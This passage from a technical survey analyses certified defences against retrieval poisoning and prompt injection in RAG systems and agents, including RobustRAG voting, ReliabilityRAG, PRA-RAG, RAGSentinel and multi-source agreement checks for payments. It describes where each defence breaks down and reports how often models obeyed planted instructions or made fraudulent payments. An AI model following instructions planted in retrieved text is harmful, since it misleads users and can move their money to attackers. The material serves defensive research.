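If text can't reliably be traced to whoever is behind it, a limit per source could instead count only identities that are expensive to fake. If each source gets one vote, an attacker facing four honest sources needs five identities to win, which would cost $50 at $10 each or $50,000 at $10,000 each. Free accounts on publishing platforms offer almost no protection, as the network of 3,755 linked accounts described earlier suggests. But a high price would also exclude small honest publishers, and it wouldn't help detect that four genuine organizations had copied the same encyclopedia.

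Detecting that kind of copying requires reliable records of origin, such as a signed history of which documents a report drew on. Liu and colleagues keep such verified information separate from the text, so a page can't gain authority just by naming an official-sounding agency. Bara points out that publishers who gain influence by seeming independent have a reason to leave shared sources out of their records. Bara also notes that a record can show that two reports used the same document but can't rule out a common source that nobody recorded.

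A cautious developer could put all pages without verified origins into one group. In the mountain example, Everest would then win four to one if its four sources had verified origins, however many names the attacker used. But an honest newcomer without a verified origin would share the attacker's group and have no vote of its own.

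## Answering from each passage separately and then voting

Sorting pages by origin determines how many votes there are, but the votes still have to be counted. A language model that reads every passage in one prompt does not count them, and nobody can work out from its answer how much any one passage contributed. RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. It was the first defence for retrieval-augmented generation with a certificate, which is a proof that a stated number of poisoned passages cannot push the quality of the result below a stated level, whatever they contain.

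Software divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω, in the order the retriever ranked them. The model then answers the question once for each group, with only that group's passages in the prompt. A fixed rule combines the answers.

Because the model answers from each group of passages in a separate call, a poisoned passage can affect only its own group's answer. If it lands in the third group, it may take over that group's answer completely, whether it carries a lie, invented statistics or an instruction to the model. The prompts for the other groups are word for word what they would have been without it, and attention operates only among the tokens of a single prompt, so a model that always takes its most likely next word will give the same answers to them.

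When groups hold more than one passage, an inserted passage can change which honest passages share a prompt, because it moves everything below it down a place. Suppose there are five honest passages, a to e, in groups of two, plus one poisoned passage that can rank anywhere among them. Depending on where it lands, the two clean groups are bc and de, ab and de, or ab and cd. The attacker still spoils only one group, but a guarantee has to hold for all three arrangements. With one passage per group, which is RobustRAG's default, an inserted passage can't change the honest groups.

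### The voting certificate

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. The model answers with a letter for each group, and an extra option lets it report that it found no information. The letter with the most votes becomes the final answer.

Suppose that k′ poisoned passages enter the top k and push out the k′ lowest-ranked passages. Of the honest passages that remain, v₁ vote for the winner and v₂ for the runner-up. Each poisoned passage casts at most one vote, so no other answer can finish with more than v₂ + k′, while the winner keeps all v₁ of its votes. The winner is therefore safe if

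v₁ − v₂ > k′.

If the attacker rewrites k′ honest passages instead, each one can cost the winner a vote and give the runner-up one. As in the earlier margin rule, the condition becomes

v₁ − v₂ > 2k′,

with v₁ and v₂ now counted over all the passages before the attack. Neither proof assumes anything about what the poisoned passages contain, where they rank or how much the attacker knows about the defence.

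With k = 10 and k′ = 2, eight honest passages are left. The table shows the worst-case results of a vote between Everest and K2 if an attacker adds two passages, or instead rewrites two of the eight.

| Honest votes, Everest–K2 | After adding two | After rewriting two |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6–1, one abstention | 6–3 | 4–3 |
| 4–3, one abstention | 4–5 | 2–5 |

The 6–1 vote has a lead of five, which is enough in both columns. The 4–3 vote has a lead of one and gets no certificate. Even so, an attacker who adds two passages can change the result only by backing K2, because Mount Fuji starts from zero and would finish with two votes. A close vote can therefore be easy to degrade but hard to steer to an answer that no honest passage gives.

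The lead is largest, at k − k′, when the vote is unanimous, so the condition for added passages can hold only while k′ is less than half of k. The same limit applies to any aggregator that has no other way to tell malicious sources from honest ones.

### Counting keywords

Free-text answers seldom match word for word. One question that Xiang and colleagues used was which species' females fake their own deaths to avoid unwanted males, and the expected answer was frogs. From five passages read separately, Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered "European common frogs", "Some frogs", "Dragonflies", "Female frogs" and "Female frogs". A vote on whole answers would give "Female frogs" only two votes, even though four of the five answers name frogs.

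RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. Grammar software picks out the informative words in each answer, such as nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, along with the phrases they form. An answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word within one passage. The software keeps every keyword whose count reaches the threshold

μ = min(αn, β),

where n is the number of groups that gave an answer, and α and β are settings. The model then receives the question and the surviving keywords, without any of the passages, and writes the final answer.

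In the example, α is 0.3 and β is 3, so the threshold is 1.5. "Frog" has a count of four, "female" and "female frog" have two, and everything else has one. The final answer is "Female frogs".

Added passages can raise a keyword's count by at most k′ and can't lower it. That divides all possible keywords into three sets.

| Count among the honest answers | Result |
|---|---|
| At least μ | Always kept |
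| At least μ − k′ but below μ | Contestable: the attacker decides |
| Below μ − k′ | Never kept |

If the attacker rewrites passages instead, they can also lower counts, so the contestable range runs from μ − k′ to μ + k′. They can also shift μ slightly, because a poisoned passage can make the model answer or abstain, which changes n. The check has to cover both effects.

Suppose an attacker adds a sixth passage to the frog example. The threshold becomes 1.8 if the model answers from that passage and stays at 1.5 if it abstains. "Frog" and "female" are kept either way. "Dragonfly" is contestable because its count can rise from one to two. "Toad" starts at zero and can reach only one, so the attacker cannot get it included. Seven keywords and phrases have a count of one, so the attacker could produce 2⁷ = 128 sets of keywords. To certify the answer, the software runs the model's final step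 on each set, scores each result against the known right answer and records the lowest score. Xiang and colleagues report that fewer than ten keywords are usually contestable, so checking every set is feasible.

The method fails when k′ reaches μ, because the poisoned passages can then insert any word and there is no finite list of outcomes to check. If h honest passages give an answer and the cap β doesn't apply, this happens once k′ ≥ α(h + k′). The attacker therefore needs at least h passages when α = 0.5, and at least h/4 when α = 0.2.

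### Voting on each word

Keywords lose most of an answer's content, which matters much more for a biography than for a name. RobustRAG's other rule for free text combines the groups' predictions as the model writes each token. For each group, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, given the answer so far. RobustRAG then sums each token's probabilities across the groups. If the largest sum exceeds the second largest by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG adds the token with the largest sum to the answer. Otherwise, it adds the token that the model predicts without any passages, which Xiang and colleagues call the no-retrieval token.

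The rule adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, so each poisoned group can add at most 1 to any token's sum. Suppose each group holds one passage and the attacker adds k′ passages. Let g be the gap between the sums of the two leading tokens when only the honest groups count.

| Gap g among the honest groups | Next token |
|---|---|
| Above η + k′ | Always the honest groups' favourite |
| Above the difference between η and k′, up to η + k′ | The favourite or the no-retrieval token, as the attacker prefers |
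| Above 0, up to η − k′ | Always the no-retrieval token |
| Anything else | No guarantee |

The first row follows the same reasoning as the vote. The attacker can shrink the gap by at most k′, so a gap above η + k′ stays above η. In the second row, the attacker can move the gap below or above η, but can't put another token far enough ahead to be chosen. In the third row, even k′ extra votes for the favourite leave the gap no larger than η, so the model always falls back on its own knowledge.

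If η is at least k′, the last row applies only to exact ties. The attacker can then make the model ignore its passages at some points in the answer, but can't insert a word of their choice. With η = 4 and k′ = 1, for example, a gap above 5 always gives the favourite, a gap of 3 or less always gives the no-retrieval token, and for any gap in between the attacker can decide which of the two appears.

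For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to zero. This keeps the model closest to its passages, but the answer is guaranteed only if the gap is larger than k′ at every token. A gap of k′ or less at a single token, even in the middle of a name, is enough to lose the certificate.

For long answers, the researchers used thresholds of 1 and 4. The certification then has to follow both branches wherever the attacker has a choice, so ten such points give 1,024 possible answers. When there were too many, they scored a random 100 and took the lowest score. The lowest score among all the possible answers may well be lower, so those figures are optimistic estimates and shouldn't really count as certificates.

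### What the tests found

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and also had models write biographies of 50 people. They took ten passages per question from Google Search, poisoned one, and put each passage in its own group. The poisoned passage either gave the model an instruction or supported a false answer. For the short questions, it repeated its message ten times to make both attacks strong. These are the results for Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA.

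| | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | RobustRAG, word by word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy without an attack | 69% | 71% | 62% |
| Accuracy with a planted instruction | 5% | 72% | 57% |
| Accuracy with a false passage | 16% | 72% | 56% |
| Attack success, planted instruction | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| Attack success, false passage | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Certified accuracy | None | 38% | 37% |

On Llama 2 7B, keyword counting cut the success rate of the planted instruction from 97% to 12% on RealtimeQA and from 93% to 10% on Natural Questions. The defence caused little loss of accuracy on short questions. The two-point accuracy gain with keyword counting amounts to two questions, so it is best treated as no change.

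Certified accuracy is the share of questions that a system is proved to get right whatever the poisoned passage contains. Ordinary RAG has none because nobody has a way to prove anything about it, but this doesn't show that some attack would defeat it every time. RobustRAG with keywords has a certified accuracy of 38%, and its observed accuracy under the two attacks was 72%. Those attacks were not designed to exploit keyword counting. A cleverer one would probably lower accuracy further, but not below 38% on these questions. The test used only 100 questions, so the certified figure could easily be ten points higher or lower on a larger set.

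Voting worked far better on multiple-choice questions. Mistral got 81% right without an attack, about the same as ordinary RAG, and 71% with a certificate. With fixed options, votes from clean passages aren't split between different wordings of the same answer, and the attacker has only a few possible results to aim for.

A model that gets no passages can't be poisoned through them, so its score from memory is guaranteed against this attacker. Mistral scored 8% on RealtimeQA from memory, far below RobustRAG's certified 38%. But on Natural Questions it scored 30% from memory, against certified figures of 26% with keywords and 29% word by word. On biographies, which a language model graded out of 100, it scored 59.4 from memory, and the best certified score was 51.2. Someone who cared only about the guarantee would do better to turn retrieval off on those two tasks. The argument for still using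 RobustRAG there is that it roughly doubles accuracy on Natural Questions without an attack, to 61% or 62%, and that it held up under the attacks the researchers tried. On Llama 2, which remembered much less, the certified scores were well above the scores from memory on every task.

The choice of questions also favoured the defence. Xiang and colleagues kept only questions for which the search returned at least 20 usable passages, which excluded obscure subjects where the only page available may be a false one.

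Newer models show the same pattern. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested keyword counting on GPT-4o-mini with one planted instruction among ten passages. The attack lowered the defence's accuracy by no more than three points on either set of questions, whether the poisoned passage ranked first or last. Without an attack, though, the defence scored about six points less than ordinary RAG on both sets, and on biographies it scored 61.2 out of 100 to ordinary RAG's 81. That last gap was so large that ordinary RAG still scored higher on biographies, by 65.6 to 60.4, when the poisoned passage ranked first. When it ranked last, ordinary RAG scored 9.8 and the defence scored 61.4.

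*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports a less favourable result for attacks that use one fluent poisoned document per question. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 57.5% of Natural Questions. Reading passages separately and adding defences at the retrieval step cut this to 25.6%, but answers took about six times as long. If every passage had one vote, a single poisoned passage could win only if no other answer got more than one vote. The attack may still have succeeded because many of the other passages didn't contain the answer, or because the model worded the same answer in different ways, so the votes for it were split. Retrieving more passages gives the right answer more chances to get a second vote. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, ordinary and certified accuracy both rose as the number of passages increased from 2 to 20, with smaller gains after 10.

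### Where the certificates run out

The first version of the RobustRAG paper reports certified accuracy for one, two and three poisoned passages out of ten, again with Mistral. "Added" passages replace the lowest-ranked ones, while "altered" means the attacker can choose which passages to rewrite.

| Poisoned passages | Multiple choice, added | Multiple choice, altered | Keywords, added | Keywords, altered | Word by word, added | Word by word, altered |
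|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 71% | 67% | 44% | 40% | 41% | 28% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% | 38% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| 3 | 53% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 20% | 6% |

The last four columns are for RealtimeQA. On Natural Questions, keyword counting fell from 46% with one added passage to 27% with three, and the word-by-word method from 34% to 4%. With five of the ten passages poisoned, certified accuracy is necessarily zero on every task.

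The decline is gradual because questions differ in how strongly the unpoisoned passages support one answer. The vote can withstand four poisoned passages when nine passages agree, but not even one when the split is 4–3. The word-by-word method declines fastest because an attacker can change an answer of several tokens by flipping only the token with the closest vote.

These tests used a strict keyword threshold, with α = 0.5 and β = 5, whereas the 71% clean and 38% certified accuracy in the earlier table came from α = 0.2 and β = 3. With those looser settings and ten passages, the threshold can't be higher than 2, so two poisoned passages are enough to insert any word the attacker wants, and no question can be certified against them. Certifying a question against even one poisoned passage requires at least five of the nine honest passages to yield an answer. A developer can't get both the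 clean accuracy of the loose threshold and the guarantees of the strict one. In one comparison on RealtimeQA, raising the thresholds cut clean accuracy from 59% to 52%.

The revised version of the paper reports 59% certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one altered passage, down from 67% in the earlier version. The figure for one added passage stayed at 71%. The revised version uses a more general procedure that works for groups of any size. The 59% figure is safer to rely on.

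### The price of keeping passages apart

Larger groups let the model compare passages, but they leave fewer votes. A poisoned passage spoils its whole group's answer, so even an otherwise unanimous result is guaranteed to hold only if the number of poisoned passages is less than half the number of groups.

| Passages per group | Groups from ten passages | Poisoned passages a unanimous vote can survive |
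|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

The word-by-word method had lowered Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA by seven points. Putting the passages in groups of three removed that loss, and some questions could still be certified against one poisoned passage, but none against two.

The number of model calls rises from one to ten, plus a final one for keywords. The delay rises much less, because each call reads a single passage. On one A100 graphics processor, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The word-by-word method also requires access to the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's service would have required a separate call for every token from every passage.

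A more serious drawback is that some answers aren't in any one passage. Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. One passage names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. A model that reads them separately can't answer from either, even if neither has been tampered with, so there are no answers to vote on. Larger groups help only if the two passages fall in the same group. With ten passages in random order and groups of two, the chance is one in nine. Xiang and colleagues left such questions out of their RobustRAG tests and list them as future work. Later aggregators such as *PRA-RAG* (2026) use combinations of passages and still have a proven bound.

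Isolating the passages can also lose a correct answer that appears in only one of them. Another RealtimeQA question was about which organization had recently suffered a cyberattack on its unclassified websites. One of the five passages reported that NATO was investigating such an attack, and the other four were about different incidents. From the separate passages, the model produced "NATO", "Several hundred US companies and organizations", an abstention, "U.S. government" and "SolarWinds". No keyword had enough support, so the software discarded them all, and the model answered incorrectly without them. Ordinary RAG got this question right, probably because the model had all five passages at once and could pick out the only one that fit the question.

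No change of threshold would fix this without weakening the defence, because the software can't distinguish a lone correct passage about NATO from a lone poisoned one. Any rule that accepts one will accept the other. The model in ordinary RAG could tell them apart only by judging from their content which fits best, and an attacker can write a passage that fits perfectly.

RobustRAG takes a vote across documents but doesn't compare the documents themselves, so it can't detect, for example, that one is a retraction of another. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) overstate this limitation in *RAGSentinel* when they object that RobustRAG discards the consensus between documents entirely, since a vote is a measure of consensus. Their own defence compares documents but also needs most of them to be honest.

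### Certified answers and true answers

The voting certificate proves that an answer won't change, even if the answer is wrong. If eight honest websites all copied the same wrong date, an 8–0 vote would protect that date as well as it would protect the correct one. The certified accuracy figures are stricter because they also require the answer to match a reference answer, so the researchers could calculate them only on test questions with known answers and passages they assumed to be clean. A developer with a live question has no reference answer and can't assume the passages are clean.

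Even a certified correct answer may contain something false. For the short questions, Xiang and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. In the frog example, if an attacker gets "dragonfly" onto the list of keywords, the model might name both animals, and its response would still count as correct.

The number k′ is also an assumption. The method does not detect how many passages are poisoned, and the proof counts passages, not sources, so an attacker with enough Sybil sources can exceed any k′ a developer assumes.

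A developer can still learn something from a live vote. Suppose the winner has u₁ votes and the runner-up u₂, and at most k′ of the passages are poisoned additions. Taking those out costs the winner at most k′ votes, and the honest passages that they displaced could give the runner-up at most k′ more. So if

u₁ − u₂ > 2k′,

the same answer would have won without the attack. With ten passages, a 7–1 vote for Everest and two abstentions, the lead of six is enough to rule out that two poisoned passages decided the result. A developer could show such answers normally and flag the closer ones for a person to check, without knowing the right answer to any of them.

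## Other ways to limit each source: trust ranks, contradiction checks and required agreement

RobustRAG's vote gives the tenth search result as much weight as the first, and it must reduce answers to letters, keywords or single tokens before counting them. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues designed for web search, also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers only to choose which passages to trust. The model then reads the full text of the trusted passages together.

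### The largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG first drops every passage from which the model answers "I don't know". A second, much smaller model then estimates how likely each pair of remaining answers is to be contradictory. ReliabilityRAG draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two passages whose answers probably contradict each other. It then picks the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. If two sets are the same size, it picks the one with the higher-ranked passages.

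Suppose passages 1, 2 and 3 name Everest, while an attacker controls passages 4 and 5, which name Mount Fuji. The contradiction test detects that passage 4 conflicts with all three honest passages. But for passage 5, it detects only the conflict with passage 3 and misses the other two.

| Set of passages | Contradictions detected inside it | Size |
|---|---|---:|
| 1, 2, 3 | None | 3 |
| 1, 2, 5 | None | 3 |
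| 4, 5 | None | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | Between 3 and 5 | Ruled out |

Two sets tie at three passages, and the software chooses the first because passage 3 ranks above passage 5. If those two passages swapped places, the same two mistakes would let the attacker's passage in and keep an honest one out. But rank matters only in a tie, so four low-ranked passages that agree always beat three high-ranked ones.

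If the contradiction test is perfect, the method works whenever more than half of the passages are honest. Honest answers then never contradict each other, and malicious answers contradict every honest one, so a set without contradictions can't include both honest and malicious passages. Because honest passages are the majority, the largest such set contains all of them and no malicious ones.

Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for an imperfect test. Let m be the number of honest passages, ε₁ the chance that the test wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest passage and a malicious one. Suppose at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and

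ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some constants μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. The probability that a malicious passage gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. With 20 passages, four of them malicious, and μ = ¼, the test can miss about a quarter of the attacker's contradictions but can raise false alarms on fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs. That second condition looks hard to meet. The test model misclassifies about 9% of sentence pairs in a standard benchmark and 30% in a deliberately difficult one, though pairs of short answers may be easier.

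Simulations gave more encouraging results. When the contradiction check wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed up to 40% of malicious ones, a malicious passage almost never got into a largest set until more than about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

Both the theorem and the simulations treat the test's errors as independent, but an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the test against one honest answer will probably get past it against the others too, because they all make much the same claim. The method also relies on the attacker's answer contradicting the honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that an answer promoting a different product will do so, which is reasonable for a question like which car sells best. But an attacker can add an invented restaurant to a list of real ones without contradicting any of them.

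### What the contradiction check adds

Shen and colleagues also ran ReliabilityRAG in the GPT-4o-mini test described earlier, with one planted instruction among ten passages. The table gives the share of 500 Natural Questions that the model answered correctly.

| | No attack | Poisoned passage ranked first | Poisoned passage ranked last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
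| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

Keyword counting lost accuracy when there was no attack, and ReliabilityRAG avoided almost all of that loss. The difference was larger for biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored between 78 and 80 out of 100 with or without the attack, compared with about 61 for keyword counting. With Mistral 7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Questions that need two passages probably remain difficult, because the first step may drop a passage that supplies only half of the answer.

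In another test, the researchers replaced unhelpful passages so that all ten contained the right answer, then poisoned the four lowest-ranked. Mistral answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with keyword counting. A perfect contradiction test would have removed all four poisoned passages.

Much of the protection may not depend on detecting contradictions. Shen and colleagues reversed the test's results at random with varying frequency. Reversing half of them made the results uninformative, yet Mistral still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with the poisoned passage ranked last, compared with 60% with the working test and 12% with ordinary RAG. Discarding passages at random, while favouring high-ranked ones, is evidently a fair defence against a poisoned passage at the bottom of the list. It helped much less when the poisoned passage was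 at the top, where accuracy was 55% with the random test, 68% with the working one and 49% with ordinary RAG.

### When the attacker gains rank

Each extra passage doubles the number of sets to check. Twenty passages make about a million sets, which a computer can search in milliseconds, but fifty make about a quadrillion. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs of passages, has the model answer from each pair, and looks for contradictions among the answers. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be drawn. In the tests, each passage's weight in the draw was 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it, so the first of fifty had about 10% of the total weight and the last had less than 0.1%.

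If malicious passages have a share η of the weight, a random pair contains none of them with probability (1 − η)². Assuming a perfect contradiction test, the guarantee holds only if this probability exceeds one half, so η must be below about 29%. The bottom 38 of the fifty passages have 28% of the weight, and the top four have 35%. With enough samples, the guarantee can therefore cover an attacker who controls the bottom 38 passages, but not one who controls the top four.

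An attacker with only the top passage also succeeds more often than theory predicts. Shen and colleagues calculate that when η is 10%, the chance of getting too few clean pairs among 20 is at most 2.1%, so the attack should fail nearly every time. But when they put a poisoned passage first, it was selected for 61.4% of RealtimeQA questions. This is probably because only 26% of the passages for these questions contained the right answer, so once the software had discarded the unhelpful passages, the poisoned one had far more than a tenth of the remaining weight. It was selected for 12.3% of questions when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last. The attack success rate fell from about 22% at the top of the list to 1% at the bottom, and at the top it was higher than with keyword counting.

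Trusting rank therefore helps only if attackers find it hard to raise a document's rank. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), the strongest attack moved a document from tenth place to about fourth on average when the list of candidates was fixed. Rebuilding the index and rerunning the whole search made attacks less effective. About one in five documents attacked at tenth place then dropped out of the top ten, and average ranks were about two places worse. An attacker can also comment on a page that already ranks well, as in the attacks on research agents through Reddit threads.

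Shen and colleagues tested only one attack designed around their defence. The poisoned passage made the model give both the right answer and the attacker's as alternatives, which the contradiction test rarely flags. When the passage came first, the defence selected it for 72.4% of questions instead of 61.4%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the final model usually chose the right answer from the two. The same attack would do more damage to a shopping recommendation, where the attacker may only want a product named as an alternative.

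### Combining representations instead of answers

*PRA-RAG* compares the passages' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. With eight retrieved passages, it forms all 56 possible groups of three and joins the three embeddings in each group into one long vector. It then picks the group whose vector is closest, by angle, to more than half of the others. If most groups contain no poisoned passage and clean groups resemble each other, this central group should be clean. The method averages that group's three embeddings, giving more weight to passages that resemble the question. An open model receives this average in place of text. For a closed model, Llama 3 8B first turns the average back into words.

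Most groups are clean only if

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n),

where K is the number of retrieved passages, ε the number of poisoned ones, n the group size, and C(K, n) the number of ways to choose n items from K.

| Retrieved passages | Group size | Poisoned passages | Clean groups |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 35.7% |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 59.6% |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 49.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 28.2% |

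One poisoned passage spoils every group that contains it, so the defense tolerates fewer poisoned passages as groups get larger. Even with groups of three, it can tolerate only about a fifth of the passages being poisoned in a long list, and one in eight in a short one. The paper's main results are for a stated poisoning rate of 20%, but the researchers rounded 20% of eight passages down from 1.6 to one, so the actual rate was 12.5%.

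The proven bound limits how far the combined embedding can move, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. In the main tests, the average bound was between 48 and 134 degrees, depending on the model, questions and attack. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so bounds this loose can't rule out a different answer. The proof also assumes a clear gap between the embeddings of clean groups and those of groups with a poisoned passage, which it needs to show that the central group is clean. An attacker who copies an honest passage and changes only the name of the mountain might leave almost no gap.

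The measured results are much better than the guarantee. With one poisoned passage among eight, four kinds of attack succeeded in no more than 9% of cases across six models and three question sets. These are the results for Mistral 7B against Zou and colleagues' attack.

| | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, attack success | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
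| Ordinary RAG | 26% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 66% | 9% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

On HotpotQA, PRA-RAG nearly eliminated the attacker's answers but gave far fewer right answers than keyword counting, so the better choice depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than a missing one. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, against 27 for keyword counting on the same hardware. With 16 passages it took about 68 seconds, or 11 when it used a random sample of 200 groups. With four poisoned passages among 20, attack success rates were at most 3%, even though most groups contained at least one poisoned passage and the guarantee no longer applied. The paper does not test an attacker who tailors passages to this defence.

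Quan and colleagues did run such tests on a related method, RAGSentinel. A separate encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage, and the software measures the change each passage makes to the encoder's internal state. It discards passages whose effect is far from the geometric median of these changes. Attackers who control fewer than half of the passages can't move that median arbitrarily far. The method takes one encoder run for the question alone, one for each passage and one call to the main model. The proof again requires an honest majority and a gap between true and false passages. Quan and colleagues report that the defence remained effective against three attacks that exploited full knowledge of its steps, but the attackers couldn't query the encoder. If a developer uses a popular public encoder, attackers may be able to query it.

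### Requiring agreement before an agent acts

A wrong answer from a chatbot can often be corrected, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone for good. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, let an agent act only if each important detail passes a separate check. For a business payment, the details are the payee, the amount and the account:

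- Several classes of source must support the payee, such as a document from the buyer, one from the seller and a response from a bank.
- The amount on the invoice must fit within what the buyer authorized in the original order, plus a small tolerance.
- The account usually comes from a single source, so it must match the payee's name at the bank and appear on a list approved in advance.

If any check fails, the system abstains and passes the decision to a person. It counts one vote for each authenticated party that an attacker would have to compromise separately, so an attacker gains no votes by copying a source or by making sources from one party look independent.

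Pandey and colleagues define two kinds of protection. The stronger guarantees the right value despite up to k corrupted parties. The weaker, safety with abstention, guarantees either the right value or no action. Which one a system achieves depends on both its voting rule and the number of sources.

In the live tests with three sources, all three had to agree, so one corrupted source made the system abstain. With five sources, the system accepted a value if at most one source disagreed, so the four honest sources were enough to get the right payment through. Three sources would also be enough if the rule allowed one dissenter, because the two honest sources would outvote the corrupted one. In general, a rule that allows k dissenters among N sources can guarantee the right value only if N > 2k.

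| Rule | Sources | Corrupted sources it can tolerate and still act correctly | Corrupted sources that could cause a wrong action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All must agree | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One may disagree | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One may disagree | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Two may disagree | 5 | 2 | 3 |

When the number of corrupted sources falls between the values in the last two columns, the system abstains. Requiring three sources to agree unanimously gives a breakdown number of one for degrading and three for steering, so an attacker can block a payment by corrupting one source but must corrupt all three to redirect it. Allowing one dissenter makes payments harder to block but easier to redirect.

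Abstaining is sometimes the only safe choice. Pandey and colleagues prove that if two different actions could each be correct with at most k corrupted parties, any rule that acts will be wrong in one of those cases. The same argument applies to the two mountains with identical passages. A detail with only one source always has this problem, which is why the account needs a list that the attacker can't alter.

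To see what each check contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time in simulations with one corrupted source.

| Check removed | Attack that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| The key that ties each document to one transaction | Bringing in an amount from another transaction |
| The list of approved accounts | Sending the money to an unapproved account with a matching name |
| The rule that certain sources must report | Leaving sources out so that one could decide alone |
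| One vote per party | Winning the vote with copies |
| Authentication of each party | Winning the vote with Sybil sources |

Each of these attacks succeeded every time without the relevant check and never with all of them in place.

The researchers then tested five models with an instruction planted in one of five documents. When the models read each document separately, all except Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instruction in all 54 attacked cases. An agent that read all the documents together made the fraudulent payment in 72% of attacked cases with GPT-5.5 and in 98% to 100% with two Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With the checks in place, there were no fraudulent payments, although zero in 54 cases is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. The system abstained in at most 3.8% of cases without an attack.

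A system that always abstained would be just as safe, so the number of correct payments matters too. In a separate comparison using Claude Haiku 4.5, a defence that refused all values from untrusted sources made no payments. One that relied on a fixed list of vendors and limits made 29% of the payments correctly but was unsafe in up to 18% of cases. A defence that required agreement made 98% of the payments correctly and made no unsafe ones.

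Pandey and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the rules, controlled one source, added copies and revised the attack after every refusal. In 2,000 simulated cases, the attacker never caused a wrong payment. The system made the correct payment when the attacker used a false vendor name, and it abstained in the other five types of attack. These simulations contained no language model, and nobody has tested a fully adaptive attacker against the live system. If the same model reads every source, a mistake it makes consistently could also affect all the votes, even when it reads each source separately.

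The largest practical obstacle is a shortage of independent sources. Of 70,966 people and organizations under sanctions, about 75% appeared to have only one independent authority behind the listing, and 15% had three or more. Of 450 software packages, about 16% seemed to have three independent confirmations of where the code came from, but two of the three depended on GitHub, so no package had more than two. Two sources are enough to detect that one of them is giving false information, but not to tell which one.

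### Why guarantees for labels don't extend to sentences

Payees and account numbers are easy to compare across sources, but sentences are harder because two correct ones may share hardly any words. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why a guarantee for a single label can't simply be repeated for each token. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes the first nine are unchanged. If an attacker changes the third, the model predicts the tenth from different text and the guarantee no longer applies. Treating the whole answer as one label avoids this problem but scatters the votes across different wordings, as in the frog example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers.

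Many changes in wording are also harmless. An instruction that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be just as safe, but changing the chemical it names could be fatal. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is close to what this report calls resistance to steering.

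Targeted Partition Aggregation divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on every token. Altering one training example can affect only one model, and so only one vote per token. The method calculates how many votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win. Suppose 20 models give 10 votes to token A, 8 to B and 2 to C. An attacker can make B win by moving two votes from A to B, but must move six to make C win, because C has to overtake both A and B. A guarantee against any change in the winner would therefore understate how hard it is to produce C.

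In one test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples among 500 models that chose which software tool an agent should use. In the median case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the examples, or 0.5%, to make the agent call a different tool. The combined models chose the right tool only 67% of the time, and running them one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Voting on several tokens at once requires fewer rounds of voting but can spread the votes across more options.

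This guarantee covers poisoned training data but not poisoned context. All 500 models would receive the same poisoned passage, which could change every vote. Ghitu and Wicker state that attacks through the prompt remain an open problem for their approach. Their analysis of text still applies to retrieval, and RobustRAG's word-by-word method handles the changing text by checking the margin at every token.

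### Comparing the methods

The table includes only methods with a proven limit, so it leaves out MADAM-RAG's debate. K is the number of retrieved passages, and N is the number of separate sources.

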